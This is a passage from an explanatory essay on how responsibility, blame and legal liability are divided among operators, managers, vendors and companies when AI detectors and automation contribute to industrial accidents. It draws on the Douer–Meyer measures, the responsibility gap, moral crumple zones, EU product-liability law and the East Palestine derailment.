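The calculation is only reliable if the operator, the detector and the process behave the same way throughout the log. Suppose an operator follows each of the first 50 alerts, then ignores the next 50 because there have been too many false alarms, and escalates nothing else. Her share over the whole period is 35%, but it was zero in the first half, and the formula gives no value for the second. The overall figure doesn't show when she stopped believing the detector.

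Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the human's share over time to see whether it settles, and testing how much it changes under different assumptions. That works for a detector with thousands of routine alerts, but less well for rare, serious alerts, because a plant may change its pumps or staff before it has collected enough of them.

The theoretical share leaves out time pressure. A controller with 20 seconds may approve a recommendation that she would have refused after four minutes with the gauges. Her measured share would reflect the lack of time, but a theoretical share based on her ability and the detector's would be the same in both cases. The prediction that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control are equivalent also needs care for this reason, because they give different results whenever the controller does not respond in time. Douer and Meyer acknowledged in 2018 that they had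 left time out, and it was still on their list of future work five years later.

The label "human share" is also misleading, because the formula counts only the operator's influence as human. In the first worked example, the 73% attributed to the system includes the decisions of the engineers who chose the threshold, the training data and the sensors. The formula can't show how many other people were involved or who they were.

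### Judging a single event

An accident investigator wants to know about one decision, which has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the second estimates how reasonable the action was, given that information.

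For the first measure, an investigator makes three estimates of the probability of a fault, using only the system's information, only the operator's own observations, and both together. The operator's share of the information is

D(both, system) / (D(both, system) + D(both, own)),

where D is a standard distance between two sets of probabilities. If the combined estimate is the same as the one based on the system alone, the operator added nothing and her share is zero.

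In the paper's numerical example, 20% of events are real faults. Taken separately, the system's alert implies a 72% probability of a fault, and the operator's own observation implies only 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, much closer to her estimate, so she supplied about 79% of the information, even though the system was generally the better detector. She dismisses the alert, but the fault is real.

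The second measure compares the expected value of her action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action − value of best action).

With the payoffs in the example, accepting the alert had an expected value of −8.4 and dismissing it had one of 7.6. Dismissing was the best choice, so it scores 1, the maximum, despite the bad result. Eight in a hundred such dismissals will be wrong. The measure has an advantage over judging the operator by the outcome because it separates this kind of bad luck from a bad decision.

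The score for any action other than the best one is less trustworthy, because it depends on the units. Accepting the alert was 16 points worse than the best action, which gives it a score of almost zero. If the investigator expressed the same payoffs in hundreds of points, the difference would be 0.16 and the score about 85%. The same action would go from indefensible to nearly as good as the best one, with no change in the facts. An inquiry would have to fix the scale before using intermediate scores, and Douer and Meyer's formula includes no rule for doing so.

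The measure is also based only on the information the operator had, not on what she could easily have obtained. An operator who follows a wrong alert without glancing at the gauge beside it may score 1, because following the alert was the best choice given the system's information alone. Failing to check available evidence is the essence of automation bias, so an investigator who relied on this score would miss it.

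### Asking what a person would have done alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, reject dividing responsibility by contribution. They criticize methods based on actual causality and on the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a group's result among its members, because these methods can assign more blame to whoever contributes more, even when that seems unfair. The same objection applies to treating an entropy-based share as a share of the blame. The operator who independently confirms alerts and the one who supplies 79% of the information both did their jobs well, but the first would get no blame for a bad outcome and the second would get most of it.

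Qi and colleagues consider a system that decides alone when it is confident and otherwise refers the case to a person. When a decision is wrong, they ask whether a person working without the AI would have made the same mistake. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and they hold the AI and the designer of the referral rule responsible. If a person would have made the same mistake, they hold the human decision-maker responsible when the system referred the case, and the AI and the designer responsible when it did not.

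This makes it possible to hold the designer responsible, which the entropy measure does not. If a leak detector fails to flag an imbalance that a controller would have recognised, the person who set the threshold bears part of the responsibility, and the controller bears none because they never had a decision to make. But the rule for referred cases is harsh, because it holds a person responsible for a mistake that, by definition, a person working alone would also have made.

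It also requires the investigator to know what someone would have decided without the AI, which gets harder the longer a plant has used the system. If operators have lost the skill to diagnose faults themselves, more of their mistakes will count as ones a person would have made anyway. Responsibility for referred cases would then move from the designer to the operator, even if the automation caused the loss of skill.

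## Who can fairly be blamed or held liable

Measuring an operator's share of a decision does not settle whether she deserves blame for a bad outcome or whether anyone owes compensation. In a hypothetical case, an AI anomaly detector at a chemical plant reports abnormal vibration in a cooling-water pump and recommends stopping it. The control-room operator approves, but the pump is working properly and the signal comes from a loose sensor. Without cooling water, the reactor overheats, and escaping hot liquid burns a contractor working nearby.

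Whether the operator is "responsible" depends on which of several questions the word refers to.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | The operator in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | What duties came with her post? | Deciding on pump stops was her job |
| Causal responsibility | What did her own contribution determine? | The pump stopped because she approved, though she may approve every recommendation |
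| Moral responsibility | Does she deserve blame? | That depends on what she knew and what she could have done |
| Legal responsibility, or liability | Can a court make her pay, or punish her? | Possibly, but her employer is more likely to pay |
| Accountability | To whom must she explain her decision? | To the plant manager and perhaps an inspector, even if she did nothing wrong |

Legal liability and fair blame often do not match. Douer and Meyer note that the law may treat a person as fully responsible for an outcome to which she contributed very little. A company may also owe compensation for an accident in which no individual behaved badly.

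### The final-say argument

The usual case against the operator is short:

1. The operator had the final say.
2. Whoever has the final say is responsible for the outcome.
3. Therefore, the operator is responsible for the outcome.

If "responsible" refers to her role, the argument shows only that the decision was part of her job. It shows that she deserves blame only if the second premise holds for moral responsibility, which has its own conditions. Matthias gives the usual ones in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper on machines that learn. A person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives. In a control room, meeting these conditions takes knowledge, control, time and authority.

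Knowledge includes what she could easily have found out. If the next screen showed a normal motor current and a normal bearing temperature, she had good evidence that the pump was healthy. She had no such evidence if the vibration reading was all she had. It also matters whether anyone had told her that a loose sensor can produce readings like those from a failing bearing.

An operator had control over the result if a different choice would have changed it. If the software would have stopped the pump after a minute whatever she did, her approval changed nothing. The time available also limited which checks she could make, since reading the motor current takes seconds but sending a technician to the sensor may take a quarter of an hour.

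Authority is the easiest condition to overlook because the operator may lack it even when the screen offers a "refuse" button. Her supervisor may have told staff to follow every pump recommendation after a colleague refused one and wrecked a pump. Douer and Meyer call this a double bind, in which a person has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Staff at the cheese factory described earlier nearly created one by blaming operators both for following an alert and for checking one.

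If the operator met all four conditions and did not look at the next screen, she deserves some blame because she neglected evidence she could have used. Having the final say is only part of the reason. If she did not meet one of the conditions, she deserves less blame, or the blame belongs to someone else.

However, an operator can't always excuse herself by pointing to her circumstances at the moment of decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an operator who skipped her training on the detector may deserve blame for not knowing its weaknesses. Earlier events can also clear her, just as they would clear a driver if someone had tampered with his brakes.

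The final-say argument has its strongest legal backing in aviation. A US federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The anthropologist Elish (2019), citing a 1983 review, reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently upheld the pilot's authority as the basis of liability. The rule makes sense because everyone on board needs to know who decides in an emergency. But it gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility, so a company that makes its control-room operator responsible without giving them authority is not applying the same rule.

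### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's user and its maker. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. For more complicated machines, the operating manual marks the boundary between the two, because it tells users what the machine will do and so gives them control over it.

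This division does not work for a machine that keeps learning during use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the people who ran the building could not have predicted it either. Some mistakes are also unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for what it does, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

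Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check and take responsibility for each output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because hospitals would use the program where they had no expert. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them, such as the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. He considers giving up these machines unrealistic.

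The gap is narrower for most of the detectors described earlier. Many of them do not learn continuously, so engineers can test each new version before using it. Staff can often estimate how many alerts will be wrong, even though nobody can predict which ones.

Matthias argues that such estimates do not help answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a mistake. This standard is too high, since engineers and managers regularly answer for risks they could estimate, even when they could not foresee the particular accident. If a manager knows that only one alert in a hundred is true and still lets those alerts stop a cooling pump, others can fairly criticise that choice. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly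 warning of the dangers.

The remaining gap consists of errors that nobody could reasonably have anticipated or estimated. For example, a new kind of fault could produce readings that the detector scores as normal, with no hint of the fault in the vendor's tests or the plant's records.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues that people often blame the nearest operator when an automated system has an accident. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a driver. Her argument differs from the responsibility gap, the idea that accidents will leave nobody to blame.

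Her two main cases involve conventional automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also left a recurring pipe blockage unresolved for weeks. The presidential commission recognised systemic causes but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Early headlines blamed human error.

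In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the aircraft's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

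Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the handover works. By that standard, if an accident happens during a handover, only the pilot can have failed. A plant can repeat this mistake when it accepts a detector. If the detector achieves the detection rate required by the contract, it counts as working, even if no operator could tell its false alerts from its true ones.

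In a third case, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. In 2023 the driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

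These cases show that a person with limited control can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, and she studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that massively overdosed patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity. The NTSB's investigation of the Marshall spill supports her point about time, because over two years it extended well beyond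 the people on shift to the company's procedures and training.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what control people need over an autonomous system to remain responsible for it. They began with weapons but intended their account to apply more widely. Like Douer and Meyer, they argue that being in the loop is not enough. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

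Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting. An image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies failed to do this because it was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The pump detector fails in a similar way if it cannot tell a loose sensor from a worn bearing. It also fails if it recommends stopping the pump regardless of whether the reactor is hot or idle, because a fault that justifies stopping a pump that nothing depends on may not justify stopping this one.

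Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. They must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This person need not be the operator, but as worded, the same person must meet both requirements. A plant fails the test if its data scientist understands the detector but thinks operations is responsible for the consequences, while its shift manager expects to take the blame but doesn't understand the detector.

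On this account, users should check before an accident whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. The account is less helpful for dividing blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably a system must track the facts, and they point out that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad goal. They also accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count. In the pump case, for example, a maintenance manager wants to save the pump and a contractor wants the reactor to stay cool.

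### Can existing practices fill the gap?

A sceptic may reply that organisations already know how to assign responsibility for things that nobody fully controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of this reply by Roorda, who argues that NATO's procedures for selecting targets leave no gap in responsibility. If commanders follow the procedures, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to act as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, they are responsible for that decision.

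The industrial equivalent would be a review before a detector goes into service. Engineers would specify which equipment it may affect and under what conditions, and a named manager would accept the remaining risk. If someone later connected the detector to a cooling pump outside those conditions and an accident followed, that person would be responsible. If the connection met the conditions, the manager would have to justify accepting the risk.

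This answers much of Matthias's argument well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance, and that social and legal rules help make people responsible, but they object that Roorda assumes current practices will be enough for any future system. In a plant, the weak point is the information behind the review. A manager who signs without knowing the detector's false-alarm rate has accepted the role, but his signature doesn't show that he understood the risk. Blaming him for an error he couldn't have anticipated would only move the crumple zone to a more senior person, though he may still deserve blame for signing without asking.

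Some accidents may remain for which nobody deserves blame, and that is not new. Matthias says that if a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance already spread such costs. Organisational responsibility must therefore ensure, even when nobody is to blame, that injured people receive compensation and that someone explains the accident and has the power to prevent another. Existing practices can do this if the company assigns those duties before an accident.

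### From the operator to the vendor

In the pump case, the fairest way to assign blame is to ask what each person or company could have known and changed.

The operator could have checked the other instruments, refused the recommendation or called someone. She could not tighten the sensor, change the threshold or reduce the number of alerts on her shift. The case against her is strong only if a quick check would have exposed the error.

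Her **supervisor** may have known that staff approved recommendations without checking them. The supervisor could have made clear that refusing was acceptable, or asked for a second opinion before anyone stopped a pump that cools a reactor. Ignoring complaints about false alerts or criticising an operator for taking time to check would be a reason to blame the supervisor.

The manager who set the threshold or the staffing is often a stronger candidate for blame than the operator. The manager had months to decide rather than seconds, had more information and options, and could have examined the alarm log or noticed that one operator was covering three units. The manager is also easier to overlook, because the timeline of an accident usually begins with the alert, long after the manager's decision.

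The **operating company** is responsible for combinations of decisions that no individual chose. One manager may have lowered the threshold while another cut the night shift, each unaware of the other's decision. It is debatable whether a company can deserve moral blame as a person can. But it can explain its decisions, pay compensation and change its budget, so it makes sense to hold it both accountable and liable.

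The integrator, the firm that connected the detector to the control system, should have known that this pump cooled a reactor. It could have required a second sensor to agree before the screen offered the option to stop the pump. The vendor knew the most about the training data and test results, and perhaps about complaints from other customers. It could have warned that loose sensors produce false alerts, or added a check for loose sensors. But it may have known nothing about the reactor or the staffing.

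The vendor therefore knew how the detector could fail, while the integrator and the plant knew the consequences a failure could have. Each can truthfully say that it lacked some of the relevant information, but that is a weak excuse if they could have shared it during installation.

Finding that the manager made a serious mistake also does not reduce the operator's blame for neglect, and both may deserve full criticism. Compensation differs from blame because the contractor's losses add up to a fixed total, which somebody has to pay.

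### Employers, negligence and contracts

People and organisations can be legally liable without meeting the conditions that make blame fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company can therefore owe compensation without having done anything that would justify a criminal conviction.

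In many legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the operator was careless, the contractor can usually claim against the company, which has more money and is normally insured. This protects the operator from most damages claims, though not from dismissal or prosecution. A company may also be liable for its own failures, such as poor training. Other rules may apply if the victim is the company's own employee. In the United States, workers' compensation generally pays without proof of fault but bars most lawsuits against the employer, which gives injured workers a reason to sue the equipment's manufacturer instead.

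Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and thereby causing harm to someone to whom one owed a duty of care. A US federal appeals court gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was away. The court held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is necessary if

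B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a second vibration sensor would cost $2,000 a year, and that without it there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $5 million accident. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the company should have installed the sensor. Courts use the formula as a guide rather than a calculation, and many never refer to it.

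The reasoning is similar to that behind the action threshold explained earlier, except that L always includes harm to everyone, not only the company's losses. A threshold that made financial sense to the company can therefore be evidence of negligence.

A company will not necessarily avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind other courts, and a refund dispute is very different from a reactor accident, but the principle would apply naturally to a plant and its detector.

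Liability between the plant and its suppliers depends largely on their contracts. Vendors of industrial software commonly cap their liability, exclude lost production and describe their product as advisory. Courts often enforce such terms between businesses, so the plant may have to bear most of its own loss. Some contracts also require the customer to verify every recommendation. If the vendor has given the operator no means of doing so, this term creates a moral crumple zone, in which the operator is blamed for errors they had no way to catch. A buyer can negotiate for access to error rates, notice of model changes and help with investigations, which may be more useful than a higher liability cap.

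### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software among products. DataGuidance notes that one of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

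The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A detector that a plant bought and installed by then remains under the previous directive, from 1985, which does not mention software. Some summaries give the date as 9 December, as the original text did until the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

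Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. Compensation is also limited to certain kinds of damage. If the pump detector was defective, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The contractor's burns | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury to the operator | Yes |
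| Damage to a neighbour's private car | Yes |
| Damage to tools the contractor uses only for work | No |
| The plant's ruined batch and damaged reactor | No |

The plant has to recover its own losses through its contracts, its insurance or other national law. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents that ratified international conventions cover.

#### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This rule could matter a great deal for safety detectors, but it does not make every missed fault a defect. A court would have to decide how many misses a user should expect.

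Courts must also consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A vendor might point to a manual that tells operators to inspect the sensor before acting. The contractor could answer that automation bias is well documented, so the vendor should have foreseen that busy operators would approve without checking. It is not yet clear which argument would succeed.

The contractor still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the contractor shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

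#### The operator's mistake as a defence

The directive limits the use of the final-say argument. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The vendor therefore could not reduce the contractor's compensation on the grounds that the operator approved the recommendation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from her employer. A contract cannot limit what the vendor owes the contractor either. But the directive protects the operator less, although she is the person most exposed to unfair blame. If the accident had injured her, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own fault.

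#### When the plant is the manufacturer

A company that develops a detector for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A company may also count as one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service. Adjusting a threshold within the range the vendor allowed would probably not be a substantial modification. Connecting an advisory detector to a pump so that it could stop the pump without approval would be much more likely to count, because it would change the product's purpose and create a new hazard.

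Manufacturers also remain liable for some defects that arise after the sale. They can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they supplied the product. This defence does not cover defects caused by software updates under their control or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. A vendor that retrains a customer's model every month therefore keeps much of the liability for it.

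#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not cover a plant that merely uses a detector it bought. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped victims with fault-based claims, including those against users of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the proposal's main provisions, including court powers to obtain evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

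The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw its AI liability proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

National law therefore still governs claims against the plant, and it differs between countries. For a detector sold after the new rules apply, the directive would help the contractor prove a case against the vendor, but not that the plant's manager chose a careless threshold. He may find it easier to sue the vendor even if the manager's decision did more to cause his injuries.

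## Who owns the decision to stop, restart or recover

A court may take years to decide who pays for the contractor's burns in the pump case. Long before that, the plant needs to know who may stop the pump, who may start it again and who will have to explain either choice. Companies sometimes call a person the owner of such a decision when all they have done is put a name on a form. A person owns a decision in a fuller sense if they have

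- the authority to choose, which includes refusing a recommendation,
- access to the relevant information,
- enough time to use it,
- a duty to answer for the choice afterwards.

These parts resemble the conditions for fair blame that an investigator applies after an accident, but a plant can check for ownership before one happens. The table shows how a decision in the pump case goes wrong when one part is missing.

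| Missing part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Authority | The operator can see that the pump is healthy, but her supervisor has told staff to follow every recommendation |
| Information | She may refuse, but her screen shows only the vibration reading |
| Time | The motor current would expose the false alert, but the pump stops before she can look it up |
| Duty to answer | An engineer lowers the alert threshold, and nobody ever asks him about the needless stops that follow |

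An operator who has to answer for a decision without the other three parts is in a moral crumple zone. The engineer's threshold affects every shift for years, but he has little reason to choose it carefully if he will never have to justify it.

### One system, four owners

When a company names a single owner for an AI system, that person is usually the owner of the detector. The detector's owner manages the sensors, the training data and the threshold, and is accountable for how often the detector misses faults or raises false alarms.

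The owner of an alert must judge it within a stated time, and needs a deputy in case they are busy. The owner of a shutdown may stop the equipment with or without an alert. The owner of a restart decides whether staff have repaired the fault or, if they haven't, whether the equipment is safe to run despite it.

In the pump case, a data engineer might own the detector, the control-room operator might own the alert and the shutdown, and the operations manager might own the restart. This division works only if each of them knows what the others are checking. Otherwise, the engineer may accept a low threshold because he expects the operator to examine every alert, while the operator approves every recommendation because she believes the engineer has tested the detector.

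### Why stopping and restarting may need different owners

A stop often has to happen within minutes on incomplete evidence. If it proves unnecessary, the plant can usually start again. This favours giving the authority to stop to whoever is closest to the equipment, however junior. There is normally time to inspect the equipment before a restart, and a mistaken restart can bring the hazard back. The decision to restart therefore suits someone who can see the inspection results and does not have to meet a production target that day.

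Suppose, for illustration, that two people judge a danger independently, and each recognises a real one 80% of the time. If either can stop the plant, they will stop it in 96% of dangerous cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). If both must agree to stop, the figure falls to 64%. Requiring agreement is more useful for a restart. If both must agree that the plant is safe, they will wrongly restart it in only 4% of dangerous cases, compared with 20% for one person deciding alone.

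In both situations, one objection is enough to keep the plant shut, which increases downtime. If two people each mistakenly see a danger in 10% of healthy cases, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will object in 19% of those cases.

The benefit of a second signature depends on the two people judging independently. If both simply accept the same analyst's opinion, wrong restarts will be as frequent as if the analyst had decided alone. Several people took part in Enbridge's decisions to restart its ruptured pipeline, but most of them relied on one diagnosis.

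When different people own the stop and the restart, one must also hand over to the other. The operator who stopped the pump may have heard a noise or noticed a smell and not logged it, and a manager who arrives two hours later will not know about it. Giving the operator a right to object to the restart preserves some of that knowledge, while the manager remains responsible for the decision as a whole.

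This division does not suit every plant. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a reactor's cooling, it needs more care than usual. Some recovery actions, such as draining a reactor or burning off a chemical, are neither stops nor restarts, and staff cannot undo them. Deciding to take one needs as much evidence as a restart, even if an emergency leaves little time to collect it.

### The detection chain at East Palestine

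In the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, nobody clearly owned the decision to stop the train, and one recovery decision was irreversible. The railroad's detectors compared bearing temperatures with fixed limits and simple trend rules, and did not use AI.

On 3 February 2023, Norfolk Southern's train 32N was heading for Conway, Pennsylvania, with 149 freight cars, including 20 tank cars carrying hazardous materials or their residues. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail-safety regulator, reconstructed the journey in a July 2024 accident report. Nine detectors, the last at Sebring, measured one wheel bearing on the 23rd car at 21°F to 44°F above the surrounding air. A healthy bearing typically runs 20°F to 25°F above it. The bearing's temperature then rose quickly.

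| Time (p.m.) | Place | Bearing temperature above the air | Who received an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F | Nobody |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F | The analyst at the alert desk |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F | The analyst and the crew |
| 8:54 | East Palestine | Bearing failed | The train derailed |

Norfolk Southern's system sent a critical alert to both the desk and the crew when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. Non-critical alerts went only to the desk. They covered bearings between 170°F and 200°F above the air temperature, bearings at least 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and suspicious rises between detectors. The Salem alert was of the last kind, so the system had detected the jump from 38°F to 103°F even though the bearing was far below the fixed limits.

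One analyst at a time handled the alerts from Norfolk Southern's entire network, working from home on a 12-hour shift. At about 8:13 p.m., the analyst on duty was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains, and he told the FRA that he did not notice the one from Salem. He had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks, according to *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2024).

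Noticing the alert might not have been enough. Under the procedure for a single temperature spike, the analyst was to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. The procedure set no deadline for these steps, named nobody to take over if he did not respond, and did not specify what the operations centre should do with the email. An inspection became mandatory only under a different alert code, which required a rising trend across several detectors.

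The crew received their first warning at 8:53:19, about 34 seconds after the bearing passed the East Palestine detector. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. The train derailed 64 seconds after the warning.

#### Who could have stopped the train?

The crew could have stopped after Salem, but nobody had told them about the bearing. The analyst had the reading on his system but little time to look at it, and no rule required him to order a stop. Whoever wrote the alert codes had both time and authority, and had already decided that one spike did not justify an inspection. In practice, that decision kept the train moving for the 41 minutes between Salem and the derailment.

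Whether the railroad should have stopped every train with a temperature spike depends on what share of such alerts came from failing bearings. Either way, the railroad could have set a deadline for calling the crew without requiring more trains to stop. A crew that knew about the spike might have chosen to stop or asked for another reading.

Investigators differed on how well the detectors performed. The FRA found that staff had calibrated them on schedule and that they worked as intended in field tests, so it concluded that the equipment did not contribute to the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times, NTSB investigators said that the trackside detectors had failed to measure the burning bearing's temperature accurately. Security camera footage from Salem supports the NTSB investigators' criticism, because it shows fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the detector reported 103°F.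 The railroad did not own the camera and could not see the footage at the time.

Both findings can be true if a detector can meet its specification and still give a reading that badly understates the danger. The owner is then accountable for the specification as well as the maintenance. A more sensitive detector, with or without AI, could have given a stronger warning at Salem, but if its output had still been treated as non-critical, it would have gone to the same overloaded analyst.

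The FRA identified the failed bearing as the probable cause and said the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed. It found no fault with the crew's training or working hours and no sign of excessive fatigue. By June 2024, Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty at the desk and was trying to increase that to three. Adding staff gives each analyst more time per alert but does not determine when an alert should stop a train.

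### The decision to burn the vinyl chloride

Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Three tank cars broke open, and their contents fed a fire. Firefighters took about an hour to learn what the train was carrying, and about two hours passed before anyone ordered an evacuation. From the start, the emergency services depended on the railroad for information.

Over the following days, Norfolk Southern's contractors grew worried about five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable chemical. They feared that it had begun to polymerise, meaning that its molecules were joining into chains and releasing heat, which could make a car explode. They recommended a vent and burn, in which explosive charges open the cars so that the contents run out and burn.

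The decision formally belonged to the incident commander, the local fire chief, who reportedly had 13 minutes to make it. He approved, and on 6 February crews blew open all five cars and burned the vinyl chloride, sending flames and smoke over the area.

The concern about heat rested partly on one car, whose temperature had risen from 135°F to 138°F. But shortly before the burn, the car had cooled to 126°F and was still cooling, according to WFMJ's *NTSB discusses final investigative report on East Palestine train derailment*. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said neither the commander nor Ohio's governor knew this. Nobody had told the commander that OxyVinyls, which made and shipped the chemical, disputed that it was polymerising. The company's experts later testified that they had been certain it was not polymerising.

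The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes the commander's decision to carry out the burn to "incomplete and misleading information" from Norfolk Southern officials and contractors. Investigators found that the burn was not necessary to prevent a tank car from failing. The alternative was to let the car keep cooling and then inspect it.

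#### How much of the decision did the commander own?

| Part of ownership | What the commander had |
|---|---|
| Authority | The formal right to approve or refuse |
| Information | The contractors' recommendation, but not the lower temperature or the manufacturer's disagreement |
| Time | Reportedly 13 minutes |
| Duty to answer | A public decision that residents and federal investigators would examine |

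He had the authority to refuse the burn, but it was limited in practice because he relied on the people recommending the burn to tell him what would happen if he refused. If they said an explosion was close, refusing would have seemed to put his firefighters and the town at risk.

The missing temperature information was the most serious gap because the reason for the burn was a suspected runaway reaction. Such a reaction should have heated the car, so a fall of 12°F was strong evidence against it. The fall could not rule out every danger in a damaged tank car, but it would have given the commander a reason to ask for more time.

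Thirteen minutes was too short for the commander to settle a disagreement between chemists, but he probably had time to ask for the latest temperature and whether the manufacturer agreed. Criticizing him for not asking is much milder than blaming him for the burn. The contractors knew what he needed to hear, and he had little reason to suspect that they had left anything out.

Norfolk Southern continued to defend the recommendation. The company said it had considered factors besides temperature, including malfunctions in the cars' pressure-relief devices, the Los Angeles Times reported. That concern was legitimate, since a car that cannot release pressure is more likely to burst. It justified watching the cars closely, but not leaving the commander unaware that the main sign of a reaction was fading.

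The company also said that nothing had prevented OxyVinyls from joining the discussion in the command centre. OxyVinyls might well have done more to reach the commander, but he could not invite its experts to present a dissent he did not know about. The NTSB's investigators said that the railroad and its contractors had withheld accurate information provided by OxyVinyls and kept insisting on the burn when the evidence should have made them reconsider.

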